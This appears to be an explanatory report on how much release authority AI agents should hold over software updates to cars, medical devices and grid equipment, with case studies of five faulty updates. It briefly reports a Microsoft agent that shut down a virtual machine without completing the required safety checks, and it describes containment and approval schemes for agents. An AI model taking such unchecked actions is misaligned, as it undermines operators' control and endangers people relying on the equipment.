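# AI agents and software updates for vehicles, medical devices and grid equipment

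## How software updates reach a fleet and where AI agents act

Makers of cars, medical devices and power-grid equipment keep changing the software on these machines after the sale. An over-the-air update reaches a machine through a network, without a visit to a workshop or clinic. A fleet is all the machines of one kind that get their software from the same maker or operator, and the update pipeline is the series of steps between finished code and software running on the fleet. Release authority is the power to send an update to machines in use, extend it to more machines, stop it or withdraw it. People have usually held this authority, with some help from automatic rules. AI agents (software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal) can now do a good part of the pipeline's work, so makers must decide how much release authority to give them over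 machines that can hurt people when they fail.

A connected car may contain 80 to 100 million lines of code, and a fully self-driving prototype more than 250 million, according to Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*. S&P Global's *Automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates landscape* (2026) reports that the software in most vehicles does not change after they leave the factory, apart from occasional updates to maps, entertainment and communications units. Most updates still need a service centre, a USB drive or a memory card.

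### One update, step by step

Bhattacharjee and Shi give an example of how a small change to one part of a car's software can affect other parts. If engineers at a self-driving car company change the neural network that recognises pedestrians, the new network may send its messages to the planning software at slightly different times, and the car may then take a different path.

In the build step, engineers decide what goes into the package. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) separates firmware updates, which change the operating system and core software, from application updates, which don't change the core. Both kinds need a check that the new module is compatible with the hardware and the other modules. Bhattacharjee and Shi go further and want code, maps, sensor calibrations, AI models and driving policies to ship as one release that installs completely or not at all. If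 an update changes the planner but not the map, the planner may look for features that the old map lacks, even though neither part is faulty by itself.

Testing comes next, to decide whether the evidence is good enough to let the update near machines in use. Unit tests and static analysis, which examines code without running it, catch simple errors. Replay tests feed recorded sensor data through the new software and compare outputs. Simulation adds millions of synthetic scenarios, including rare ones, though Bhattacharjee and Shi accept that simulation alone cannot prove safety. In shadow mode, the new software runs on real vehicles and receives live data but controls nothing. Any of these can serve as an approval gate, a point in the pipeline that an update cannot pass without a stated decision or test result. If a gate is too lax, a fault can reach vehicles on the road.

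Someone must then sign the package, after deciding that it is the exact one that passed the tests. Code signing adds a cryptographic mark that lets a machine check who issued the software and that nobody has altered it. The mark doesn't show whether the software is good, so if the maker signs the wrong package, or a thief gets the key and signs one, every machine will accept that package as genuine.

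To choose which cars receive an update, the maker needs an accurate record of each car's hardware and software version, because a fleet mixes model years, sensor sets and onboard computers. An error in that record can put software on hardware it was never built for.

In a staged rollout, the maker sends the update to successively larger parts of the fleet, with a check before each step. The first machines in use to receive it are the trial group, which engineers often call the canary group. The decision at this stage is which machines to put in that group. Bhattacharjee and Shi want it to be small but representative. A trial on new cars in a sunny city, for example, would reveal little about how the update works on older cars in snow.

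The car downloads the update in the background and installs it only when parked with enough charge. Many designs have two storage partitions, so the car can write the new version to the idle one while the old version keeps running. Without such precautions, a power failure during installation can leave a controller with neither version intact.

Activation, the switch to the new version, is a separate step. Before activating the update, the car verifies signatures and checks that its components exchange data fast enough and in matching formats. If one controller switches over and another does not, the braking system may receive messages in the wrong format.

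The maker then monitors the measurements and fault reports that machines send back (telemetry). Someone must decide in advance what to measure and how large a deviation counts as a problem. Bhattacharjee and Shi suggest tracking signals such as unexpected braking and system reboots, and comparing cars that have the update with cars that don't. The maker can miss a real fault if the threshold is too loose, or halt a sound safety fix because of chance variation if it is too tight.

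If the numbers look normal, the maker widens the rollout from a few vehicles to a city and then to several cities. If it does this too early, any fault that didn't appear in the trial group spreads to more vehicles. Waiting too long is also harmful, because the rest of the fleet keeps the defect that the update would fix.

If the numbers look bad, the maker can stop the rollout or withdraw the update. Stopping prevents further installations but doesn't fix cars that already run the new software. Those cars need a rollback, a return to the version they ran before. When that isn't possible, they need a safe state, a condition in which a machine that cannot work properly does no harm. For a car this may mean staying parked, but switching off is not a safe state for a ventilator while a patient depends on it.

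### Why a fleet is harder to manage than a web service

Web companies also use staged rollouts, and most experience with AI agents in release work comes from web software, which is a forgiving setting. For example, in a demonstration in *Fix It Before They Feel It*, Microsoft employee saziz_msft (2025) deliberately put slow code into a live web application, raising response times from about 50 milliseconds to about 1,500. Roughly five minutes later, an AI agent had restored the old version by swapping the application's two deployment slots, one of which still held the healthy code.

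Vehicles cannot take critical updates while moving or carrying passengers, so a large fleet needs days or weeks to change version. Withdrawing an update by replacing the software also has to wait until each vehicle is parked and empty. A patient may depend on an implanted medical device without a pause. Grid equipment belongs to operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as power plants and substations, and the electricity has to keep flowing while the software changes.

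Some cars also miss the first update attempt and stay on old software because they are parked underground or in rural areas with poor coverage. Patchy connectivity makes telemetry harder to interpret too, since a car that stops sending data after an update may be in a basement garage, or the update may have disabled it.

Physical repair is slow, and for an implant it can require surgery. Some vehicle changes require technicians to recalibrate sensors, so garage space limits how quickly a fleet can be updated. In 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, corrected software that misjudged objects such as chains and gates. Bhattacharjee and Shi report that the company installed the fix, a software patch and a new map, at its central garage to keep sensors and software synchronized.

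Mechanical wear also tends to appear machine by machine, whereas a software fault is present in every copy. A maker that updates thousands of vehicles at once can spread one defect across a whole service area before the first report arrives. Bhattacharjee and Shi therefore recommend frequent, small updates, because engineers can trace a fault in a small change more easily and reverse the change with less disruption. Updating more often means that somebody or something must make many more release decisions.

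### What an agent adds to a fixed rule

Software already makes some of those decisions without any AI agent. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe automated monitors that halt or reverse a rollout when safety measurements differ significantly between updated and older vehicles. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a typical fixed rule for a conversational product with three layers of tests. The release proceeds if every check passes. A pass rate below 60 per cent in any layer blocks it, and anything in between goes to a person. The same results always produce the same decision, and anyone can read the rule beforehand. However, only the first layer is an automatic gate in that product's pipeline, and people weigh the results of the other two.

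Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, define an AI agent as a system in which a language model is central to selecting and carrying out actions towards a goal, with the outcome of each action informing the next. If reboots rise in the trial group, a script compares the number with its threshold, while an agent can read the fault logs, find that all the reboots come from one hardware variant, trace them to a code change and propose halting the update for that variant alone. The agent can also settle on a wrong explanation and act on it. Ge and colleagues point out that the steps an agent takes can vary from one run to the next, and that a new model or a reworded prompt can change behaviour that developers had already accepted. Updates to the agent therefore need checking too.

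The line between an agent and a simple script is not always sharp. In the Microsoft demonstration, the agent rolled back whenever responses were more than 20 per cent slower than normal, which a short script could have done. The agent contributed more through related jobs, such as searching the code and filing a report for developers. "Agent" also has an older, narrower sense in machine learning. Bhattacharjee and Shi helped to train an agent of this kind that chooses how to split an update into patches to save bandwidth and memory, but has no authority to release updates.

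Release authority comes in four degrees.

| Degree | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Examines the update or the telemetry and makes a recommendation | Decide, and carry out the step |
| Act after approval | Prepares a specific action and carries it out once approved | Approve or refuse each action |
| Act within set limits | Acts without asking, inside limits on the type, size or timing of the action | Set the limits and handle everything outside them |
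| Act alone | Releases, widens and withdraws updates, and can change the limits | Review afterwards, if at all |

The same agent can have different degrees of autonomy at different steps. For example, it may be allowed to stop a rollout within set limits but only advise on whether to widen it. Published scales divide the range differently, such as the five levels for deploying AI models in *ZGCM-1* (2026).

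### What agents do in ordinary software releases

Commercial products already cover the first three degrees. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, previewed an advisory agent in June 2026. It reviews each code change, runs the software in an isolated environment and writes tests for that change instead of repeating a standard set. Its report ends in a recommendation, and AWS's *What's new* lists "BLOCK", "Deploy with Caution" and "Insufficient Data" among the current options. AWS says it built the agent because AI coding tools produce changes faster than people can review them, and reviewers under pressure approve changes without looking closely.

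Microsoft's agent for running cloud applications offers the next two degrees as settings. In Review mode, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*, the agent proposes an action, such as restarting a service, and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts at once, within its access permissions, and reports what it did. Those permissions can be broad. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* states that the agent can run any command available through the company's command-line tool, including ones that modify or create resources. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in live systems, but the same documentation lists Autonomous as the default for each new incident response plan, so a customer who follows the advice has to change the setting.

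AWS chose the opposite default. Since August 2026, its agent has been able to carry out operations that an operator explicitly requests, but any that create or modify something are off until the customer enables them.

No system in the most relevant review, *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026), reaches the fourth degree. The review covers research prototypes and commercial tools for ordinary software pipelines. It separates work inside a pipeline run, such as writing a patch or repeating a test, from changes to the pipeline's own rules, such as approval gates, deployment policies and rollback thresholds. No agent in the systems examined could change the rules without human approval. The agent in the Microsoft demonstration also applied a rollback threshold that a person had written. Barnes and colleagues selected examples instead of searching systematically, and they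 relied partly on vendors' documentation, so a company could be letting agents do more in private.

They also expect the boundary to move through small extensions of authority that each look reasonable but together shift control from people to agents. Microsoft recommends the first stage of such a process in its guidance, which advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the kinds they consistently approve to Autonomous.

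Usage figures are less reliable than product documentation, because many come from companies that sell these tools. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* reports that 72 per cent of respondents use agents for IT operations and software delivery, but it does not separate agents that advise from agents that act. The Chinese internet company ByteDance uses a language-model tool called LogSage to diagnose pipeline failures and help repair them. LogSage has processed over a million pipeline runs, according to *LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (2026).

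People's stated willingness to delegate to agents depends heavily on how the question is asked. Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move into Production* (2026) reports that the consultancy Caylent found 98 per cent of business leaders would let agents change live systems under specific conditions. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) describes a survey that asked which arrangement people prefer for incidents. Only 8.5 per cent chose an agent that handles everything with review afterwards, while 30.5 per cent wanted the agent to raise the alarm and a person to decide on the rollback, and 23.5 per cent wanted the agent to attempt a repair that a person could override. The two results are compatible because almost anyone would agree to let an agent make changes if the conditions were strict enough.

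Vendors are now trying to make such conditions enforceable. On 1 December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that turns a customer's limits into formal rules and proves mathematically that an agent will stay within them. Wheatley (2026) notes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that most businesses still have a person review critical decisions. A mathematical proof could guarantee that an agent never sends an update beyond the trial group in the first two days. It would not establish whether the update is safe to send more widely on the third day, which depends on the telemetry.

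### What the record contains for vehicles, medical devices and the grid

The vehicle industry has research prototypes of AI agents and sales material for them. In *LLM-Based Approach for Enhancing Maintainability of Automotive Architectures* (2025), a language model drafts a description of the vehicle's system with a new device added, and the workflow generates code only if the design satisfies every constraint. In *CyberLLM* (2026), Petrovic, Jeddou and Ben Fraj built agents that find and repair security flaws in vehicle software under a guard that restricts their actions. Fixed rules alone found 34 per cent of the 47 flaws planted in nine control-unit modules. Adding the language model raised this to about 70 per cent, with no false alarms on clean code. A benchmark of nine modules cannot show how the agents would manage a release to a fleet.

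The sales material makes broader claims. Upstream's *Turning fleet data into decisions in the Physical AI era* promotes an AI product for tasks such as spotting updates that make vehicles worse. The trade fair CWIEME Berlin describes "autonomous OTA orchestration" that covers validation, deployment and rollback. Neither documents a deployment with a named fleet and a record of the agent's decisions.

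Where a named manufacturer describes its process, people start the update. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports that at Daimler Truck North America, the company that operates the trucks sees which vehicles qualify and starts the update remotely. The driver then gets a prompt in the cab, and installation begins once the truck meets the preconditions, which typically include being parked. Release authority at Daimler is already split between manufacturer, operator and driver before any AI agent is involved.

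As of early December 2026, there is no known public account of a vehicle fleet in which an AI agent has sole authority to release software updates. How widely agents are used in updating medical devices and grid equipment remains an open question. It cannot be settled with evidence from vehicles, because medical device and grid equipment makers and operators work under different rules and with different machines.

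## What faulty updates have done

Five faulty updates have public records detailed enough to trace what changed, how the fault spread and how people repaired it. They affected office and hospital computers, plug-in hybrid cars, a phone app for insulin pumps, a nuclear power plant and a large grid battery. As far as the records show, people and fixed rules made all the release decisions.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

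CrowdStrike's security software monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the computer. Hospitals use the software, although CrowdStrike doesn't make medical devices or vehicles. The company has published an unusually full account of what went wrong with a faulty update.

CrowdStrike sends out two kinds of update. New versions of the program go through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind is a small data file listing patterns of behaviour for the installed program to look for, so that customers' computers can recognise new attacks quickly. CrowdStrike treated these files as configuration data, not code. An automated checker called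 the Content Validator examined each one before release. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told Congress that the company released 10 to 12 such updates every day and had sent the faulty one to all customers in one session, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

The fault began in the program, not in a data file. On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11, which could detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The file that defined the format of these detection patterns listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch got past each check:

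- When engineers built the program, no tool compared the two numbers.
- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases. In all of them the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value.
- A stress test on 5 March passed, because its test pattern also accepted any value.
- CrowdStrike released four patterns to customers between 5 March and 24 April. These had wildcards in the 21st field too, and they worked.
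- On 19 July the company released two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The Content Validator approved it, because its rules allowed for 21 values.

On customers' computers, the program then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It had no safeguard against reading past the end of the list, so it read memory outside the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons the company believed the July release was safe: the March stress test, trust in the Content Validator, and the earlier successful releases. But the four earlier successes involved patterns that never used the 21st field, so they were no evidence that a pattern using it would be safe. The staged rollout of version 7.11 hadn't exposed the mismatch either. The flawed code had gone first to the company's own computers and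 early adopters, and was then on customers' machines for almost five months without doing harm.

CrowdStrike sent the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had hit more than 8 million Windows devices, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers question CrowdStrike exec over July IT outage* (2024). Computers that were off or offline during that time were not affected.

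The withdrawal stopped more computers from downloading the file, but it could do little for those that had already crashed. They had the file on disk, and CrowdStrike's driver loads early in the Windows start-up, so a restarted computer could read the file and crash again before it had time to fetch the corrected one. Someone had to start many of the machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. The number of Windows machines in contact with CrowdStrike did not return to about 99 per cent of its usual level until 29 July, ten days after the release.

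The outage grounded flights and took television broadcasts off the air, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage*. It also affected US federal agencies, including the one responsible for cybersecurity. Advisory Board (2024) reports that the Massachusetts health system Mass General Brigham cancelled all scheduled nonurgent surgery, procedures and visits, and that Cone Health in North Carolina cancelled many of its own. One doctor couldn't open electronic patient records or send prescriptions to pharmacies, and went back to writing on paper. Because these accounts come from individual hospitals and practices, they don't show how many patients were harmed.

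The missing checks were simple. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the check that compares the number of fields with the number of values, and they had it in their build tools by 27 July. They added the safeguard against reading past the end of the list on 25 July. The company also began sending out data files in stages, waiting after each stage to collect telemetry, and gave customers more control over when and where the files install. This fault would have been hard to miss in a trial group because it crashed a computer the next time Windows sent the program the relevant kind of event.

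### Jeep Wrangler 4xe, October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep offered owners of its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrid an infotainment update, which they accepted by clicking a message on the screen. Bell (2025), in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, reports that the update was followed over the weekend by error messages, sudden losses of power on the road, and cars that had to be towed.

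The update changed software in the telematics unit, which handles the car's outside communications. Afterwards, the unit could fail to complete its exchange of messages with the hybrid control processor, which WardsAuto describes as the central computer of these cars. The processor might then reset. If it reset while the car was moving, the car could lose drive power without warning.

Some owners' cars wouldn't start. Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* points out that this was the safest way for the fault to appear, since the car was already parked. Others reported that the engine shut down on a highway. When drivers followed a message to put the car in park, the car wouldn't shift back into drive.

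Jeep cancelled the update when its engineers learned of the problem, and on Saturday evening it began to send an automatic fix that restored the previous version. Bell bases this on an internal notice to dealers that someone posted on social media. Owners didn't have to click anything, but they had to keep the car switched on for at least ten minutes in a place with good mobile coverage, then switch it off and on again. Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes*, notes that the fix came too late for the many owners who had already left their cars with a dealer. According to owners, at least a few dealers didn't know that the update had caused the trouble.

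The formal safety process started later. FCA US, which makes Jeeps, gave the dates in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), its filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 October | FCA's safety compliance office opens an investigation and meets engineers to work out the failure and the affected cars. NHTSA telephones to say it has received over 200 complaints. Transport Canada emails about seven more. |
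| 15 October | FCA counts 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports, 55 other service records and no warranty claims that may relate to the fault, all received since 10 October. It knows of no accidents or injuries. |
| 16 October | An internal committee decides that a safety defect exists. |
| 17 October | FCA files a recall of 24,238 vehicles from model years 2023 to 2025. |

The formal finding of a defect came six days after the first complaint, which is quick for a recall. But the engineers had withdrawn the update three days before the safety office opened its investigation, so most of the drivers' protection came from the withdrawal.

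Detecting a faulty update also depends heavily on which signal the maker watches. Five days after the release, FCA had received more than a hundred requests for help but no warranty claims, so a monitor that tracked only warranty claims would have detected no problem by then. Complaints to NHTSA amounted to under 1 per cent of the 24,238 recalled vehicles, although FCA estimated that all of them had the defect. Many owners with a faulty car never complain to a regulator, and some cars probably got the old software back before anything went wrong.

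It's still unclear why Jeep's checks failed. FCA left the cause of the defect blank in its filing, so outsiders can't tell whether the company tested the new telematics software with the hybrid processor and missed the fault, or never tested the two together. The filing also describes the interim fix vaguely, as "an update to the backend policy", which may or may not be the return to the old version described in the dealers' notice. On 23 October, FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) told dealers to stop selling the affected vehicles and said the final remedy was still under development.

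### Tandem's insulin pump app, 2024

Tandem Diabetes Care makes the t:slim X2, a pump that delivers insulin under the skin and adjusts the dose to the patient's glucose readings. The t:connect phone app shows information from the pump and gives the user limited control over it. On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of the app for iPhones, which could stop the pump even though it did not change the pump's own software.

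Version 2.7 of Tandem Diabetes Care's t:connect iPhone app, which connects to an insulin pump, sometimes crashed. The iPhone's operating system restarted the app automatically, and it could then crash again. This cycle repeated on and off, and the extra Bluetooth traffic between phone and pump drained the pump's battery. If the battery ran out, insulin delivery stopped. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* warns that too little insulin can lead to high blood sugar or to diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill. The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app in the United States, and the FDA, which regulates medical devices there, put it in Class I, its most serious category.

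Restarting the crashed app, normally a helpful step, gradually drained the Tandem pump's battery, so a user might go to bed with a working pump and wake up after it had shut down. Tandem therefore told users to make sure the pump was at or near full charge before they went to sleep, and to carry backup supplies.

Tandem started the recall on 18 March and wrote to all affected customers on 26 March, asking them to install version 2.7.1. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall* reports that the company knew at that point of one injury that had required medical intervention. By 15 April, 224 injuries had been reported. The letter and the publicity probably led patients to connect earlier shutdowns with the app and report them. A decision in March based on the known injuries would have used a far lower count than the one available a month later.

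Version 2.7.1 did not fully solve the problem. On 9 August Tandem told customers that some pumps were still losing charge too fast. On 20 August, more than six months after the original release, it issued version 2.8.2 to correct the fault. Patients had to get the new version from Apple's App Store for the fix to take effect.

In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events, with two hospitalisations and no deaths. This is lower than the FDA's earlier figure of 224 reported injuries, probably because Tandem counted only cases with confirmed high blood sugar or a need for medical intervention. Neither notice identifies the test that should have caught the crash loop or states whether Tandem had measured the pump's battery life with the new app before release.

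### The Hatch nuclear plant, March 2008

On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on one computer at the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia, and Unit 2 went into an emergency shutdown that lasted 48 hours. Krebs (2008) reported the incident in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, drawing on the report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an interview with Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology.

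The computer was on the plant's business network and did not control the reactor. It collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise the data on the two systems. When the engineer restarted the computer, its data reset, and the synchronisation reset the data on the control system too. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the water reserves that cool the nuclear fuel, and they shut the reactor down.

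Southern Company's spokeswoman said that the emergency systems had worked as designed and that the plant was never in danger. Shutting down is the safe response when a reactor may have lost its cooling water, so the design did protect against a misleading signal. But Joe Weiss, a control systems consultant whom Krebs interviewed, estimated that replacement power during such shutdowns costs about $1 million a day, and added that each automatic shutdown relies on safety systems that could themselves fail.

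The company's technicians, reviewing cyber vulnerabilities, had already found that computers on the business and control networks could send data both ways, but they hadn't yet acted on the finding. The engineer who installed the update didn't know that it synchronised data in both directions, or that restarting one machine would reset the other. A rule requiring someone who knew the control network to review the update might have prevented the shutdown. Afterwards, the plant's engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected servers.

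The Hatch incident is public partly because nuclear operators have to report unusual events. Weiss told Krebs that other kinds of plant don't make such events public and had probably had similar ones. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often updates cause trouble in the power industry.

### The Hornsdale battery, 2019

A case involving the Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia is a better documented example from the grid, because it ended in a court judgment with an agreed statement of facts. Hornsdale is a very large lithium-ion battery, with a capacity of 100 megawatts at the time. One of its jobs is to steady the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 hertz in Australia and drops when a power station fails. The market operator paid Hornsdale to be ready to raise its output within moments of such a drop.

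How strongly the battery responds to a change in frequency depends on a setting called droop, the percentage change that would take the battery to full power. A higher droop means a weaker response. At 10.05 am on 23 July 2019, Tesla, which helped to operate and maintain the battery, updated the battery's firmware. CommBar Matters' *HPR penalised $900,000 for contraventions relating to provision of back-up services*, a barristers' summary of the case, says the update left the droop at 3.7 per cent. The owner had agreed to 1.7 per cent when it registered the battery. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Big Battery owner fined for not delivering promised capacity during outage* describes the change as accidental.

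Nothing crashed, and the battery kept charging and discharging. The problem showed only on 9 October, 11 weeks later, when the Kogan Creek power station in Queensland unexpectedly stopped generating and the battery delivered less than it should have. With the wrong setting, it could no longer supply the 41 megawatts offered for a fall to 49.5 hertz. The response is inversely proportional to the droop, so a droop of 3.7 per cent gives only about 46 per cent (1.7 ÷ 3.7) of the response that 1.7 per cent would give to the same disturbance.

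By the time Tesla corrected the setting on 14 November, the battery had failed to comply with 185,738 instructions from the market operator. The count is so high because the operator issues instructions every five minutes and each one counted separately. The battery's owner, Neoen, repaid about A$3.4 million and agreed to a penalty of A$900,000. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services* (2022), Neoen called the breach accidental and stressed that the Australian Energy Regulator had accepted that no actual loss or damage occurred. The regulator was more concerned about the next disturbance, because the market operator plans for emergencies on the assumption that every supplier can do what it has offered to do.

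In setting the penalty, the judge weighed the owner's insufficient monitoring of the battery's performance against the fact that the breach was inadvertent. A simple comparison of the droop setting with the registered value after the update would have revealed the error on the first day. The case also shows that an owner can be held responsible for an update that another company installs, since Tesla changed the firmware but the battery's owner was the defendant.

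### What the failures have in common

Engineers often blame such failures on treating a change as minor, not testing how parts work together, and releasing an update to everyone at once. The five incidents support these explanations to different degrees.

| Incident | What the update changed | What went wrong elsewhere or later | How widely it went out at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | A data file | Windows crashed | All customers in one session |
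| Jeep | Telematics software | The hybrid processor reset | Not published |
| Tandem | A phone app | The pump's battery ran down | Not published |
| Hatch | One business computer | The reactor shut down | One computer |
| Hornsdale | Battery firmware | The response to a frequency drop was too weak | One site |

In four of the five cases, the update changed something that seemed remote from the dangerous part of the system. CrowdStrike is the only company known to have had a formal rule that gave such changes a lighter process. It released code in stages, but not data files. The files were in fact data, but they were still risky because they could make kernel code do something it had never done before. In the Jeep, Tandem and Hatch cases, somebody plausibly underestimated the change, but no published document shows how the companies classified it. Hornsdale is the exception, because the firmware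 directly controlled the function that failed.

The evidence that failures come from combinations of parts is stronger. CrowdStrike's new pattern was valid under the Content Validator's rules, and the installed program had run for months without trouble, but the two didn't work together. At Hatch, the computer restarted normally and the safety systems responded properly to the data they had. Tandem's app was faulty by itself, but it became dangerous only because the phone restarted it automatically and the pump's battery was limited. Testing each part separately would have missed most of the danger. Hornsdale is again the exception, since a wrong number in a single setting was enough to cause the failure.

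Of these updates, only CrowdStrike's is well documented as having gone to everyone at once. Jeep and Tandem have not published whether or how they staged their releases. A trial group was impossible at Hatch and Hornsdale because each update went to a single installation. Power plants and large batteries are often one of a kind, or differ enough in their settings that success at one site is weak evidence of success at the next. Such equipment has to be protected mostly by tests before installation and checks on the machine immediately afterwards.

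None of the sources attributes any of these faults to an AI agent. When the committee's chairman asked whether AI had decided to launch the CrowdStrike update, Meyers answered that "AI was not responsible for making any decision in that process." CrowdStrike's product does use AI models to detect attacks, but the faulty file was separate from them. The Hatch and Hornsdale incidents happened before today's kind of AI agent existed. The sources on Jeep and Tandem do not mention AI, which is weaker evidence that it was not involved, particularly as Jeep's filing gives no cause.

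An agent might not have done better. If one had reviewed the CrowdStrike release, it would have seen the same passed tests and record of successful releases, and it could easily have approved the file unless it also examined the code. A short fixed rule could have caught the mismatch, and another could have caught the wrong setting at Hornsdale. Rules for the Jeep and Tandem faults would have been harder to write in advance, because someone first had to suspect that a telematics unit could stop a car or that a phone app could drain a pump's battery.

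## Four views on who should decide a release

AI agents can now carry out most steps of a release, and engineers and officials disagree about how much of the decision to give them. Some would let agents decide within set limits. Others want an accountable person to make every decision that affects safety. A third group wants fixed rules to determine what is released, with agents only advising or objecting. Many people who protect industrial plants prefer to update rarely and keep the equipment off networks. Most people in this debate are thinking of cloud services or industrial control systems, not cars or insulin pumps, so some of their arguments apply to a fleet better than others.

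### Agents decide within set limits

The first argument for delegating release decisions to AI is the volume of code to review. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google is bringing AI into site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Organisations that use AI coding assistants are aiming for up to four times their earlier productivity, and human review can't grow as fast as machine-written code. Carmakers face similar pressure. They release frequent updates to automated driving software, and The Embassy of Good Science's *A case study on safety engineers using AI tools* describes a growing push to speed up the safety approvals.

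Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, argue that modern web services produce more logs and measurements than engineers can interpret. Releases are delayed while someone works out whether a failed test points to a real fault, or whether noisy figures from the trial group are good enough to act on. They estimate that such decisions can lengthen the time between finished code and release by up to 30 per cent, and they mention an incident in which people took two hours to start a rollback.

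Google has built systems for this kind of reading. One of them, Detectr, collects complaints from social media, support tickets and product forums, discards the irrelevant ones, groups the rest and sends engineers a report on each likely outage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit it with reducing the time outages affected customers by hundreds of hours in total. Another system gathers logs, recent changes and similar past incidents within about two minutes of an alert. Something like Detectr might have helped Tandem, which started its recall five weeks after releasing the faulty pump app. But neither Google system can change the service. The difficulty of reading telemetry is a better reason to let agents read it than to let them act on it.

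*Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) gives the fullest argument that agents should also act. Mehta manages engineers at Microsoft, which sells an agent for running cloud applications. If every meaningful action needs approval, Mehta writes, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time." An agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one incident, so a person who approves every call does most of the work. Approving only the plan gives that person no control over what follows, because the agent may change its plan between any two calls.

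Mehta assumes that the agent will eventually do something wrong and puts the limits where it can't reach them. At Microsoft, the agent's code runs in a separate virtual machine that can connect only to permitted destinations. Instead of a real password or access key, the agent gets a stand-in that works once, for one operation at one destination. A program outside the virtual machine swaps the stand-in for the real credential. In an update pipeline, the same design could let an agent request a signature for one package and one group of vehicles without holding the signing key.

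These limits don't stop an agent from taking a permitted action at the wrong moment. One of Microsoft's agents, for example, shut down a virtual machine without finishing the required safety checks. Mehta therefore wants an independent guard to score each action on the operation, its target, and whether the evidence for it is current and corroborated. Low-risk actions would go ahead and the rest would wait for a person. By that standard, pausing a rollout because of new crash reports would score very differently from sending new braking software to every car based on last week's data, even if both take a single command.

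Google's engineers have a similar scheme, in which an agent at first needs human approval for every change and gains authority only for specific, well-defined situations. The system checks the risk of each action under current conditions, because taking a group of servers out of use may be harmless on an ordinary night but dangerous when regional demand peaks. Every tool that an agent uses must offer a dry run, which predicts the effects of an action without carrying it out. Google measures whether an agent is ready by testing it nightly on recent real incidents. A proposed repair counts as correct only if it names the exact program and version, so a general suggestion to roll back does not count.

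*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) adds that an agent's abilities should not settle what it is permitted to do. In its example, an agent that maintains a company's data systems can run long workflows by itself, but a supervisor still approves the consequential steps. The company can later loosen or tighten this arrangement without retesting the agent's abilities. Even the supervised arrangement depends on output that people can check against known facts, short chains of reasoning and reversible repairs, and a vehicle update may offer none of these.

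For now, the companies that sell agents are more cautious in practice than in argument. Mehta reports that every change to Microsoft's live systems still needs human approval and that the agent can't delete anything. Mehta also calls the risk-scoring guard the least settled part of the design. The product Microsoft sells is more permissive, since customers can switch approval off. AWS says its field aims to make software change and operations "increasingly autonomous", but promises customers on its product page that "nothing runs until you approve."

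The evidence of benefits is also thin. Baqar and colleagues moved one web application to an AI-run pipeline and reported faster releases with fewer failures. Their results are partly simulated, and the numbers in their table don't match those in their text. The share of releases that caused a failure falls from 8.5 to 5.9 per cent in one and from 9.8 to 6.1 per cent in the other. Experts judged about 85 to 88 per cent of the agents' decisions correct. That accuracy may be tolerable for a web dashboard that can be rolled back quickly, but Baqar and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to embedded systems, which include the computers in cars and pumps.

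### Accountable people decide

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains the most authoritative statement of the view that people should make safety decisions. Nine government agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work, joined by the National Security Agency's AI security centre, the FBI, and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

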